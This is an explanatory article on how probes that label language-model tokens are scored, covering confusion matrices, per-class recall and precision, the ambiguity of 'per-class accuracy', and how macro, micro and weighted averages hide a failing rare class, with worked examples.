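# Per-class and overall scores for probes that classify tokens

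## How a probe labels tokens and how each class is scored

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to test what they encode. Many probes on language models do token classification, which means they label every token (a word or part of a word), for example as part of a person's name, part of a place name, or neither. Most tokens are neither. Researchers compare the probe's labels with labels that people have assigned or checked, then report a score for each class, an overall score for the test set, or both. These scores can differ widely because some classes are much larger than others. For example, a probe may label 95% of all tokens correctly and still miss nine in ten members of a class that makes up 2% of them.

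### Tokens, layers and hidden activations

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. The tokenizer usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. The model represents each token as a list of numbers and recomputes that list in a series of steps called layers. Each layer computes a token's new list using the lists of other tokens in the text, so "bank" gets different numbers near "river" than near "loan". The list that one layer computes for one token is the token's hidden activation. Papers also call it a hidden state, representation or contextual embedding.

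Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, probed a version of BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, with 12 layers and 768 numbers (activations) per token at each layer. They ran the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* through it and tested whether the final layer's activations separate words for characters, times, places and causes from everything else. Their annotators treated some phrases, such as "in front of", as one unit, while BERT's tokenizer splits a single name like "Netherfield" into several pieces, so they averaged the pieces' activations for each labelled unit. This affects every count that follows, because a "token" in a table of probe results is often the annotators' unit and not the model's.

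Labels also depend on context. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) gives the example of "Qatar", which it treats as strongly favouring the location class, although the token's exact reading depends on the words around it. A list of place names would label most such tokens correctly, and a probe on contextual activations might also get some of the rest right.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the word "probe" for classifiers that they attached to every layer of image-recognition networks without altering the networks. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the work on language to two 2015 studies of word embeddings and describes the method formally. A model $f$ turns an input $x$ into an output, and $f_l(x)$ is what it computes at layer $l$. The probe $g$ is a separate function that maps $f_l(x)$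 to some property $z$, such as a word's part of speech, and researchers train it on its own labelled data set. The score depends on the probe and that data set as well as on the model. A good score shows that a classifier can extract the property from the activations, but Belinkov stresses that it does not show that the model uses the property.

EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source tools for studying language models, distinguishes probes trained on individual tokens from probes trained on a single list of activations for a whole passage, which researchers get by averaging the tokens' activations or keeping only the last token's. A passage-level probe produces one label per text, while a token-level probe produces hundreds per page, and almost all of them may be the same.

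### Training and testing a linear probe

A linear probe has one set of weights for each class. For a token with hidden activation $h$, it multiplies each number in $h$ by the matching weight for class $c$, adds up the products and adds a constant $b_c$. The sum is the class's raw score, or logit. A function called the softmax then turns the $K$ raw scores into probabilities:

$$P(y=c\mid h)=\frac{\exp(w_c\cdot h+b_c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(w_k\cdot h+b_k)}$$

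Softmax exponentiates each raw score to make it positive, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. Suppose a probe with the classes "other", "name" and "cause" computes raw scores of 2, 1 and −1 for a token. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, their sum is 10.48, and the probabilities are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 (rounded). The probe labels the token "other", the class with the highest probability. Alain and Bengio (2016) wrote the probe as softmax$(Wh+b)$, and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) also defines linear probes by $Wh+b$.

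With five classes and 768 activations, the probe in the study by Bei and colleagues has 3,845 adjustable parameters, compared with roughly 110 million in BERT itself. The probe is kept small because a more powerful classifier can memorise which label goes with which word, and its score then reflects the classifier more than the model. Belinkov describes an experiment on this problem by John Hewitt and Percy Liang. They gave word types random labels, which a probe can only memorise, and compared accuracy on those labels with accuracy on the real ones. The gap tended to be wide for linear probes and narrow for non-linear ones.

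Training adjusts the weights and constants and leaves the language model frozen. The usual target is the cross-entropy loss, the average over all $N$ training tokens of the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the true class:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i\mid h_i)$$

A token whose true class got a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the cross-entropy sum, and one whose true class got 0.1 adds about 2.30. Minimizing this sum is a convex problem for a linear probe, as Alain and Bengio point out, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Every token adds one term, so a class with 2% of the tokens supplies 2% of the terms. For this reason, Li, Sun and colleagues (2019) call cross-entropy "accuracy-oriented" in *Dice Loss for Data-imbalanced NLP Tasks*, and they argue that training on unbalanced labels biases the model towards the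 majority class. The usual remedy is class weighting, which makes errors on rare classes count for more in the loss.

A probe has to be scored on tokens it was not trained on. With hundreds of activations per token and few labelled examples, a probe can fit chance patterns in its training set, and Alain and Bengio warn that measurements from such a probe would be meaningless. Bei and colleagues trained on 3,561 tokens and tested on 1,527, and they stratified the split so that each class kept the same share in both parts. Their rarest class had only 25 tokens in total, so an unstratified split could have left none in the test set. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. It splits the tokens into training and test portions once, before any layer is probed, so that all 49 sets of activations use the same split. It rescales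 the activations with statistics from the training portion alone, and it trains a second copy of each probe on shuffled labels to measure the score expected by chance.

Held-out tokens are still a weaker test than held-out texts. Splitting individual tokens at random, as the *Pride and Prejudice* study does, can put neighbouring words from one sentence in both the training and test sets. The same word can also appear in both sets in much the same role. This probably inflates the score somewhat, and may do so most for a rare class made up of only a few word types.

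### Why one class holds most of the tokens

Token labels usually mark a feature that most words in a text don't have. In named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations, annotators put every word outside a name into a class called O, for "other". Nemoto, Kitada and Iyatomi (2024), in *Majority or Minority*, counted the O tokens in four labelled corpora. O made up 82.2% of the tokens in CoNLL2003, a standard English benchmark built from news text, 88.3% in the larger English corpus OntoNotes 5.0, and 82.2% and 93.4% in two Japanese corpora.

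Other counts are similar. Li and colleagues found about 170,000 O tokens and 34,000 entity tokens in CoNLL2003, or five to one, and a ratio of eight to one in OntoNotes 5.0. *Focusing on Potential Named Entities During Active Label Acquisition* (2021) reports that entity tokens make up 17% of CoNLL2003 and 8% of NCBI-Disease, a medical corpus whose only entity type is diseases. The small differences between papers are probably due to counting different parts of a corpus.

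Annotators commonly split each entity type further by marking the first token of a name differently from the tokens that continue it, so the four entity types of CoNLL2003 become eight classes plus O, and OntoNotes 5.0 has 37 classes. The smallest CoNLL2003 type, "miscellaneous", accounts for 14% of the entities, or roughly one token in forty before that split. Other tasks are even more imbalanced. When researchers treat reading comprehension as token labelling, only the start and end of the answer count as positive, and Li and colleagues found 169 negative tokens for each positive one in the QUOREF data set.

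Some tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging, have no leftover class because every word gets a tag, although nouns still outnumber interjections. The *Pride and Prejudice* data fall between the extremes, with 70.1% of tokens in the leftover class and 0.5% in the causality class.

Skew this large affects how to interpret a score. Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. If the score were the percentage of OntoNotes tokens that the probe labelled correctly, it would be slightly worse than labelling every token O.

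### The confusion matrix

All of a class's scores come from the confusion matrix, a table of counts with a row for each true class and a column for each label that the probe assigned. As an example, an invented test set has 1,000 tokens in three classes: "name" for tokens in a person's name, "cause" for words such as "because" and "therefore", and "other" for the rest.

| True class | Labelled "other" | Labelled "name" | Labelled "cause" | Row total |
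|---|---|---|---|---|
| other | 890 | 8 | 2 | 900 |
| name | 16 | 64 | 0 | 80 |
| cause | 18 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Column total | 924 | 72 | 4 | 1,000 |

The diagonal cells (890, 64 and 2) count the tokens that the probe labelled correctly. Every other cell counts errors, and its position shows which class the probe mistook for which. For instance, the 16 in the second row counts name tokens that the probe labelled "other". *Metrics and scoring*, the manual of the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, also uses rows for true classes, but notes that other references swap the axes. A reader who confuses rows with columns will mistake recall for precision.

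To score one class, analysts collapse the table into two categories, tokens in the class and tokens outside it. Tokens of the class that the probe labelled correctly are true positives (TP), and those it labelled as something else are false negatives (FN). Tokens of other classes that it labelled as the class are false positives (FP), and all remaining tokens are true negatives (TN). For "cause" the counts are 2 true positives, 18 false negatives, 2 false positives and 978 true negatives. The true negatives include the 24 tokens that the probe confused between "other" and "name", because neither label is "cause".

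### Support, prevalence, recall, precision and F1

Support is the number of test tokens that truly belong to a class, which is the row total, here 900, 80 and 20. Prevalence is support as a share of all tokens, here 90%, 8% and 2%, and neither measure depends on the probe.

Recall is the share of a class's true tokens that the probe labelled correctly, TP / (TP + FN). The denominator is the class's support, so you can compute recall from the class's own row alone. For "cause" it is 2/20, or 0.10. In medicine, recall is called sensitivity.

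Precision, computed down the column, is the share of tokens given a label that truly belong to it, TP / (TP + FP). The probe used the label "cause" four times and was right twice, so its precision there is 0.50. If it had never used the label, precision would have been zero divided by zero, which scikit-learn reports as 0 by default. A precision of 0 in a table may therefore mean either that every use of the label was wrong or that the probe never used it.

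F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$. Substituting the counts gives the form in Li and colleagues, 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP), whose denominator is the row total plus the column total. For "cause", F1 is 4 / (20 + 4), or 0.17, whereas the ordinary average of 0.10 and 0.50 is 0.30. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a probe cannot get a high F1 if either its precision or its recall is low.

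| Class | Support | Prevalence | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| other | 900 | 90% | 890/900 = 0.99 | 890/924 = 0.96 | 1780/1824 = 0.98 |
| name | 80 | 8% | 64/80 = 0.80 | 64/72 = 0.89 | 128/152 = 0.84 |
| cause | 20 | 2% | 2/20 = 0.10 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 4/24 = 0.17 |

Scikit-learn prints these columns, apart from prevalence, in what it calls a classification report, followed by averages over the classes.

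Changing the mix of classes in the test set can change a class's precision without changing its recall. If there were ten times as many "other" tokens (9,000) and the probe made errors at the same rates, the rows for "name" and "cause" would stay the same, and so would their recalls. But the probe would wrongly label 80 "other" tokens as names instead of 8. Precision for "name" would fall from 64/72 (0.89) to 64/144 (0.44), and F1 from 0.84 to 0.57, although the probe and the language model had not changed. Precision and F1 for the same class in two corpora are comparable only if the class is about equally common in both.

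### Two meanings of "per-class accuracy"

Accuracy usually means the share of cases that a classifier gets right. For a single class, this definition doesn't specify which cases to count, and papers count them in two ways.

Per-class accuracy is usually computed over only the tokens that truly belong to the class, which makes it the same as recall. For "cause" it is 10%. It can also mean one-versus-rest accuracy, the fraction of all tokens for which the probe is right about whether the token belongs to the class. This is (TP + TN) / N, which for "cause" is (2 + 978) / 1,000, or 98%.

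Both figures are correct arithmetic on the same row of the same table. The true negatives account for the distance between them: 978 of the 980 correct answers are tokens that have nothing to do with causes and that the probe did not call causes. Rewriting the formula as 1 − (FN + FP) / N makes the weakness plain. A probe that never uses the label "cause" has no false positives and 20 false negatives, and its one-versus-rest accuracy is 1 − 20/1,000, again 98%. The measure gives the same mark to a probe that found two causes at the price of two false alarms and to a probe that cannot find any. In general a probe that ignores a class scores 1 minus the prevalence, so the rarer the class, the better total failure looks. In the invented example the ranking even turns upside down:

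| Class | Recall | One-versus-rest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| other | 98.9% | 95.6% |
| name | 80.0% | 97.6% |
| cause | 10.0% | 98.0% |

The second usage also appears in university teaching. *Model Evaluation 5* (Raschka, 2020), a set of lecture slides, works through a three-class matrix of 90 cases under the heading of balanced or average per-class accuracy, and it averages the one-versus-rest accuracies of 83/90, 71/90 and 78/90. The classifier finds all three members of the smallest class, so recall for that class is 100%, but it also assigns seven cases from another class to it, which lowers its one-versus-rest accuracy to 92%. For a rare class that a probe mostly misses, one-versus-rest accuracy is instead higher than recall.

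The term "balanced accuracy" is also ambiguous in software. Scikit-learn computes it as an average of recalls, while the Python library mlxtend has separate settings for "average per-class (balanced) accuracy" and "scikit-learn-style balanced accuracy".

The problem also appears in research papers. *When AI Evaluates Its Own Work* (2025), a study of physics exercises that a language model wrote and then judged, averages scores over classes to account for class imbalance. This works for precision and recall. For accuracy, however, the paper averages (TP + TN) / N over the classes, and true negatives inflate every term. Readers can see this because the paper prints its formulas in full. If a table has only a column headed "accuracy" with one number per class and no formula, readers can't tell how the numbers were calculated.

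When the supports are known, arithmetic can often show which kind of per-class score a paper reports. Recall on 20 tokens can only be a multiple of 5%, so a score of 98% for a class with a support of 20 cannot be recall. A score very close to 1 minus the class's prevalence may also be one-versus-rest accuracy. If every class, however rare, scores above 95% but the overall score does not, the per-class scores are very likely one-versus-rest.

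### Where a class's errors go

Recall gives the size of a class's failure and the rest of the row gives its direction. Dividing each row of the confusion matrix by its total, which scikit-learn does on request, turns the counts into shares:

| True class | Labelled "other" | Labelled "name" | Labelled "cause" |
|---|---|---|---|
| other | 98.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| name | 20.0% | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| cause | 90.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

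The diagonal now holds the recalls. The probe labeled 90% of the "cause" tokens and 20% of the "name" tokens as "other". It never confused "name" with "cause", so all its errors are between one of these small classes and the large "other" class.

The same errors are hard to see in the scores of the large class, "other". The 18 misclassified "cause" tokens make up 90% of their own row but only about 2% of the 924 tokens in the "other" column. They lower the precision of "other" from 0.98 to 0.96.

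This pattern is common in real data. Nemoto and colleagues report that the imbalance in named entity recognition typically causes models to mislabel entity words as O. Bei and colleagues found that their probe mislabeled times, places and causes as the leftover class rather than as one another, and named the effect "Boundary Leakage".

A row of the confusion matrix does not show why the probe mislabelled tokens, however. If a probe labels most causes as "other", the activations may hold no usable trace of causality. They may also hold a clear trace that the probe underuses, because its training loss rewarded favouring the class with 900 tokens over the class with 20. The 18 mislabelled tokens look the same in the matrix either way. The probabilities behind the labels are more informative. They distinguish a "cause" token with probabilities of 0.45 for "cause" and 0.50 for "other" from one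 with 0.01 and 0.98, which the matrix counts as the same error.

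## What an overall score computes and when it conceals a failing class

The probe in the invented example found only 2 of the 20 "cause" tokens, but it labelled 956 of the 1,000 tokens correctly, so its overall accuracy is 95.6%. Accuracy is one of several formulas that reduce a confusion matrix to a single number. Other common formulas give scores as low as 0.63 for the same matrix, mostly because they weight the 20 "cause" tokens more heavily.

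### Accuracy as a weighted sum of recalls

Let $n_c$ be the support of class $c$, and $TP_c$ the number of its tokens that the probe labelled correctly. Accuracy adds up the correct tokens of every class and divides by the total, $N$. Multiplying and dividing each term by the class's support gives

$$\text{accuracy}=\sum_c\frac{TP_c}{N}=\sum_c\frac{n_c}{N}\cdot\frac{TP_c}{n_c}=\sum_c\pi_c R_c$$

where $\pi_c$ is the prevalence of the class and $R_c$ its recall. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, write out the two-class version. In the example the sum is 0.890 for "other", 0.064 for "name" and 0.002 for "cause". With perfect recall, "cause" would have supplied 0.020.

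Prevalences add up to 1, so the error rate is $\sum_c\pi_c(1-R_c)$, and a class that the probe misses entirely adds its prevalence to the error rate. Missing every "cause" token therefore lowers accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, and missing every "name" token lowers it by at most 8. The "miscellaneous" type in CoNLL2003 covers roughly one token in forty, so a probe could miss all of them and still reach about 97.5% accuracy.

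The identity also works backwards, from a published accuracy to what it guarantees about a class. The worst case for a class is that every error falls on it, which gives a floor:

$$R_c\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\text{accuracy}}{\pi_c}$$

An accuracy of 95.6% on 1,000 tokens means 44 errors. If all 44 fell on "other", its recall would still be 95%, but if they all fell on "name", its recall would be 45%. Only 20 tokens are "cause", so the probe could misclassify all of them and still have 95.6% accuracy. Accuracy can thus conceal complete failure on any class whose share of the tokens is no larger than the error rate. For a probe with 95% accuracy, this includes every class with 5% of the tokens or fewer.

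If this probe assigned "other" wherever it now assigns "cause", its accuracy would still be 95.6%. It would mislabel the two causes that it now labels correctly, but it would correctly label the two "other" tokens that it now labels "cause".

### What a probe can score without information

The majority-class baseline is the score from always predicting the most frequent class. Here it is 90%, and the probe made 56 fewer errors than the baseline's 100. It correctly labeled 64 names and 2 causes but mislabeled 10 "other" tokens. Hand and colleagues give an extreme case, noting that an error rate of 1% is hardly impressive if 99% of the objects belong to one class.

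Always predicting "other" is a harder baseline to beat than random guessing. A probe that picked each of the three labels equally often at random would get 33.3% right, and one that guessed each label as often as its class occurs would get 81.7%, the sum of the squared prevalences. In a paper, "chance" may refer to any of these three baselines.

*We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (Vickers, Monti and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect on GLUE, a collection of English-language tests. On the test that asks whether a sentence is grammatical, a guesser that knew only the class frequencies reached 58.1% accuracy, and a small language model trained on the task reached 79.7%. The guesser scored 1.2 and the model 57.0 on informedness, a measure designed so that guessing earns about zero and perfect classification earns 100.

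Maximising accuracy can require never predicting a class. Hand and colleagues describe a population in which 45% to 49% of the people with any given set of measurements are sick. Calling everyone healthy minimises the error rate but misses every sick person. The same could happen to a probe. If the activations raised the probability of "cause" from its base rate of 2% to 45% on every true cause, but "other" remained slightly more likely, the most accurate probe would never predict "cause", even though the activations carried a good deal of information about it.

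### Averages over classes

A macro average is the unweighted mean of a score over classes. Macro recall, which scikit-learn computes as balanced accuracy, is (0.989 + 0.80 + 0.10) / 3, or 0.63. It differs from accuracy only in weighting each recall by $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, instead of by the class's prevalence, so "Cause" gets a third of the weight instead of a fiftieth.

Macro F1, as most papers compute it, is the mean of the three F1 scores, (0.976 + 0.842 + 0.167) / 3, or 0.66. Weighted F1 weights the same three scores by support, which gives 0.90 × 0.976 + 0.08 × 0.842 + 0.02 × 0.167, or 0.95. The "other" class contributes nearly all of that 0.95.

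Two further scores adjust accuracy for chance. Cohen's kappa asks how often two labellers would agree if each kept its own label frequencies but assigned labels independently. In the example the true labels are 90%, 8% and 2% of the tokens, the probe's labels are 92.4%, 7.2% and 0.4%, and the expected agreement is 0.90 × 0.924 + 0.08 × 0.072 + 0.02 × 0.004 = 0.837. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the probe covers:

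$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}=\frac{0.956-0.837}{1-0.837}=0.73$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) has the same numerator. Its denominator is $\sqrt{1-\sum_c\pi_c^2}\,\sqrt{1-\sum_c b_c^2}$, where $b_c$ is the share of tokens that the probe assigned to class $c$. Here the denominator is 0.161 and MCC is 0.74.

The table shows how these scores change when only the probe's performance on "cause" changes. It compares the original probe with the version that never predicts "cause" and one that finds 18 of the 20 causes. It also includes the majority-class baseline.

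| Score | Finds 2 of 20 causes | Never uses "cause" | Finds 18 of 20 causes | Labels everything "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.972 | 0.900 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.971 | 0.853 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.841 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.842 | undefined (0/0) |
| Macro F1 | 0.662 | 0.606 | 0.909 | 0.316 |
| Macro recall | 0.630 | 0.597 | 0.896 | 0.333 |

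Raising recall on "cause" from 10% to 90% adds 1.6 points to accuracy and about 2 to weighted F1, a difference that many readers would overlook. It adds 27 points to macro recall, 25 to macro F1, and 10 or 11 to kappa and MCC. The probe does far better than chance, as its kappa of 0.73 shows, but nearly all of that margin comes from names. Neither kappa nor MCC would have revealed that a class had 10% recall, and both barely change when the probe stops predicting the label.

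### Micro F1, with and without the "other" class

Micro F1 pools the counts of all classes before computing a single F1. It equals accuracy when every token has exactly one true label and gets exactly one predicted label, because each mislabelled token is then a false negative for its true class and a false positive for the class the probe assigned. The 44 errors thus give 44 false negatives and 44 false positives, and micro F1 is 2 × 956 / (2 × 956 + 44 + 44), or 0.956.

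The identity holds only if every class is counted. Harbecke, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Why only Micro-F1?*, point out that researchers in relation classification, the task of labelling how two entities in a sentence are related, usually leave out the "no relation" class, which makes up 79.5% of the standard data set TACRED. Leaving out "other" in the example removes the 890 correct "other" tokens from the score. An "other" token labelled "name" then counts only as a false positive, and a name labelled "other" only as a false negative. That leaves 66 true positives, 10 false positives and 34 false negatives, so micro F1 is 132/176, or 0.75.

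So the same probe could have a "micro F1" of 0.96 or 0.75, depending on whether the leftover class is counted, and a paper may not state which. The lower figure is more useful because correct labels on the leftover class don't inflate it. It still depends little on performance on "cause", since 80 of the remaining 100 tokens are names, and the probe that never uses the label "cause" scores 0.74.

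Harbecke and colleagues propose weights between the extremes, such as those proportional to $n_c^{3/4}$. In the example, this raises the weight of "cause" from 2% to 4.7% and gives a weighted mean F1 of 0.92.

### The two formulas called macro F1

Macro F1 has a second definition. Instead of averaging the F1 scores, some researchers average precision over the classes, average recall over the classes, and take the harmonic mean of the two averages:

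$$\text{mean of F1s}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_c\frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}\qquad\qquad\text{F1 of means}=\frac{2\bar P\bar R}{\bar P+\bar R}$$

In the example, mean precision is 0.78 and mean recall is 0.63, so the F1 of the means is 0.70, while the mean of the per-class F1s is 0.66. The F1 of the means is higher because, when precision and recall are averaged first, high precision on one class can make up for low recall on another. When each class has its own F1, the low recall on "cause" lowers that class's score however high its precision is.

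Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, prove that the F1 of mean precision and mean recall is never lower than the mean of the per-class F1s, and that the two are equal only if precision equals recall in every class. The largest possible gap is 0.5 for an even number of classes and $0.5-1/(2K^2)$ for an odd number, which is 0.44 for three classes. One of their test matrices comes close to the limit. It has 100 tokens of class A and 10,100 of class B, and the classifier labels everything A except for 100 tokens of B, so it is right on 200 of 10,200. Class A has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01, class B has the reverse, and each has an F1 of 0.02. The mean of the F1s is therefore 0.02, but mean precision and mean recall are both 0.505, and so is their F1.

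Gaps that large are rare, but much smaller gaps can change the ranking of classifiers. In another of Opitz and Burst's examples, biasing a classifier towards one class raises the F1 of the means from 0.50 to 0.55 and lowers the mean of the F1s from 0.49 to 0.48. They recommend the mean of the F1s, and ask researchers to at least state which formula they used. If a table lists precision and recall for every class, readers can work out which formula produced the overall score.

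### Five properties of an overall score

Papers often justify a macro score by saying that it treats all classes equally. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) breaks this idea down into five properties and proves which scores have them.

| Score | Monotonicity | Class sensitivity | Decomposability | Prevalence invariance | Chance correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
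| Accuracy (micro F1) | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Macro recall | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Macro precision | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Macro F1, mean of F1s | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Macro F1, F1 of means | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Weighted F1 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Cohen's kappa | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| MCC | no | yes | no | no | yes |

**Monotonicity** means that an extra correct token never lowers the score and an extra error never raises it. Macro recall is monotonic because a new token changes only the recall of its own class, raising it if the label is right and lowering it if the label is wrong. Weighted F1 is not monotonic. If a probe labels 10 names and 10 causes all as "name", F1 is 0.667 for "name" and 0 for "cause", so weighted F1 is 0.333. If the test set gains an eleventh name, which the probe wrongly labels "cause", F1 for "name" drops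 to 0.645. But weighted F1 rises to 0.338, because "name", the class with the higher F1, now has 11 of the 21 tokens.

Kappa can even rise when a probe makes another error. If a probe labels 98 "other" tokens, one name and one cause all as "other", its kappa is 0. Adding a second name that the probe mislabels as "cause" raises kappa to 0.24, because the extra error lowers the expected agreement more than the actual agreement.

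**Class sensitivity** means that the effect of a token on the score depends on the token's class. In the example, correcting one mislabelled token adds 0.1 points to accuracy whatever its class. It adds 1.7 points to macro recall if the token is a cause and 0.04 if it is an "other", a ratio of 45 to 1, which is the ratio of the two classes' supports. Weighted F1 is also class-sensitive, since it computes a separate F1 for each class before averaging, but it lacks the other four properties.

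An overall score is **decomposable** only if it is an unweighted mean of class scores, each computed only from that class's own row and column of the confusion matrix. Macro recall meets this condition by definition. Weighted F1 does not, because its class weights differ. The F1 of mean precision and mean recall does not either, because it mixes each class's precision with the recall of all the others.

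**Prevalence invariance** is the strict form of "treating classes equally". It holds if the score stays the same when the test set contains more or fewer tokens of some class and the probe makes errors on that class at the same rates. Recall passes because the extra tokens multiply its numerator and its denominator by the same factor. The other scores all fail. In the earlier variant of the example with ten times as many "other" tokens, the same probe gets these results:

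| Score | 900 "other" tokens | 9,000 "other" tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Macro recall | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy | 0.956 | 0.985 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Macro F1 (mean of F1s) | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| MCC | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Accuracy goes up and kappa goes down, although the probe has not changed. The higher accuracy is also below the new majority-class baseline of 98.9%. Opitz shows that rescaling the confusion matrix until all classes are the same size, which he calls prevalence calibration, makes every score independent of class prevalence. Accuracy then equals macro recall, and kappa equals macro recall rescaled so that chance is 0, which gives 0.44 for this probe.

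A metric has **chance correction** if the highest score a probe can expect while ignoring its input is known and depends only on the number of classes. Macro recall has this property. A probe that assigns "other", "name" and "cause" at random in fixed proportions has, on average, a recall on each class equal to the proportion for that label. The proportions add up to 1, so macro recall averages 1/3, whatever the class mix. Opitz explains this with a bookmaker who offers fair odds. A correct bet on a cause pays 50 coins for each one staked, because causes are one token in 50, and a correct bet on "other" pays 1.11. Someone who always bets on "other" breaks even. The probe in the example would finish 889 coins ahead after 1,000 bets, and 720 of those coins would come from the 80 tokens that are names. For accuracy and weighted F1, the ceiling depends on the data, and labelling every token "other"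 scores 0.90 and 0.85 respectively.

Macro recall comes out best here partly because of the properties Opitz chose to formalise. Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, use a different list, which includes symmetry, meaning that the score stays the same when the true and predicted labels are swapped. Macro recall isn't symmetric, because the swap turns it into macro precision. They suggest averaging the two, which gives 0.71 for the example. They also prove that no score for two classes can be monotone, have a constant baseline for random labels and behave like a distance, in the sense that two labellings close to a third are close to each other. The last two requirements force a labelling with two false positives to score at least as well as one with a single false positive, which breaks monotonicity. The choice of score therefore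 depends on which properties matter for the purpose.

### Carrying a score over to another class mix

Prevalence invariance has a practical use: recall measured on one corpus is a reasonable forecast for another with a different class mix. Precision is not, but one can compute it for the new mix from quantities that do carry over. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, give the formula:

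$$P_c=\frac{\pi_c R_c}{\pi_c R_c+(1-\pi_c)F_c}$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the prevalence in the new corpus, and $F_c$ is the false-positive rate, the share of tokens outside the class that the probe puts in it. For "cause", recall is 0.10 and the false-positive rate is 2/980, or about 0.002. At the original prevalence of 2%, the formula gives the measured precision of 0.50. It gives 0.20 in a corpus where causes are 0.5% of the tokens, and 0.84 where they are 10%. Hand and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a fraud detector that is right on 99% of fraudulent and 99% of legitimate transactions. If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, 91% of the transactions it flags are legitimate.

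The reverse calculation is impossible because precision alone does not determine recall. Opitz therefore advises reporting recall for each class if there are few classes. He also notes that the denominator in the formula is the share of tokens that the probe assigns to the class, which researchers can measure by running the probe on the new text without labelling it. They still need an estimate of how common the class is.

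A change in prevalence can also reverse which of two classifiers has the higher F1, as Brabec and colleagues show. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two automated judges that flag rule-breaking responses by language models, on 1,000 responses of which 83 break the rules. Judge A finds 63 of the 83 and raises 133 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.45. Judge B finds 47 and raises 69 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.47. If half the responses broke the rules and each judge kept the same error rates, F1 would be about 0.80 for A and 0.69 for B.

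All of this assumes that the tokens within a class look the same in both corpora and only the class proportions differ. With three or more classes, using a single false-positive rate also assumes that the other classes keep their proportions to one another. If those proportions change, the denominator needs a separate term for each true class.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) tests the formula, and so the assumption, on a detector that scans share-index futures prices for economic announcements. The detector's precision averaged 0.955 on two sets of dates where announcements were common (100% and 82% of the dates). On a third set, where 10.5% of the dates had an announcement, precision was 0.183. The formula's prediction was close, at 0.177, but it used the detector's recall on that third set. The paper's counts put recall at 0.90 on the first set and about 0.66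 on the third. With the first set's recall, the formula would have predicted 0.23, which is much closer to the measured precision than 0.955 is, but less accurate than 0.177.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a medical test usually has lower sensitivity (recall) and higher specificity (recall on healthy people) where a disease is rarer, because more of the patients there are borderline cases. They cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. They conclude that adjusting the predictive value for prevalence corrects only part of the difference.

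Some words are also harder to classify than others. "Because" nearly always marks a cause, but "since" may refer to time, so a probe will probably do worse on a novel that favours "since" than on one that favours "because", even if causes are equally common in both. Recall measured on one chapter of a book is more likely to hold for the next chapter than recall measured on a novel is for a medical abstract.

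### What macro averages conceal

Macro recall is 0.63 for the example, and it would also be 0.63 if recall were 10% on names and 80% on causes, or 63% on every class. You therefore can't tell from macro recall which class fails. With many classes, you may not even be able to tell that one does, because total failure on a class lowers macro recall by at most $1/K$, just as it lowers accuracy by at most $\pi_c$. For the 37 classes of OntoNotes 5.0, $1/K$ is 2.7 points.

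Opitz suggests two variants that respond more strongly to a single bad class. The geometric mean of the three recalls is 0.43, and the harmonic mean is 0.24. Both fall to zero if any recall is zero, so they are useful for detecting a failing class but are poor summaries of overall performance. A probe with excellent recall on 36 classes and zero recall on one gets the same score as a probe that fails on every class.

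Macro scores also depend heavily on very few tokens. In the example, classifying one more or one fewer cause token correctly changes macro recall by 1.7 points, so a macro average has a large sampling error when a class is rare. Harbecke and colleagues compared two relation classifiers on the SemEval-2010 Task 8 test set. One led by 89.1 to 88.4 on micro F1, and the other led by 87.8 to 82.7 on macro F1. One of the 18 scored classes had a single test example, which can shift macro F1 by up to 5.6 points, more than the 5.1-point gap. The reversal may therefore be largely due to that one example. On TACRED, by contrast, two models were one point apart on micro F1 (71.5 and 72.5) but 17 points apart on macro F1 (43.1 and 60.3), which suggests a real difference on the rarer relations.

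### When accuracy is the right score

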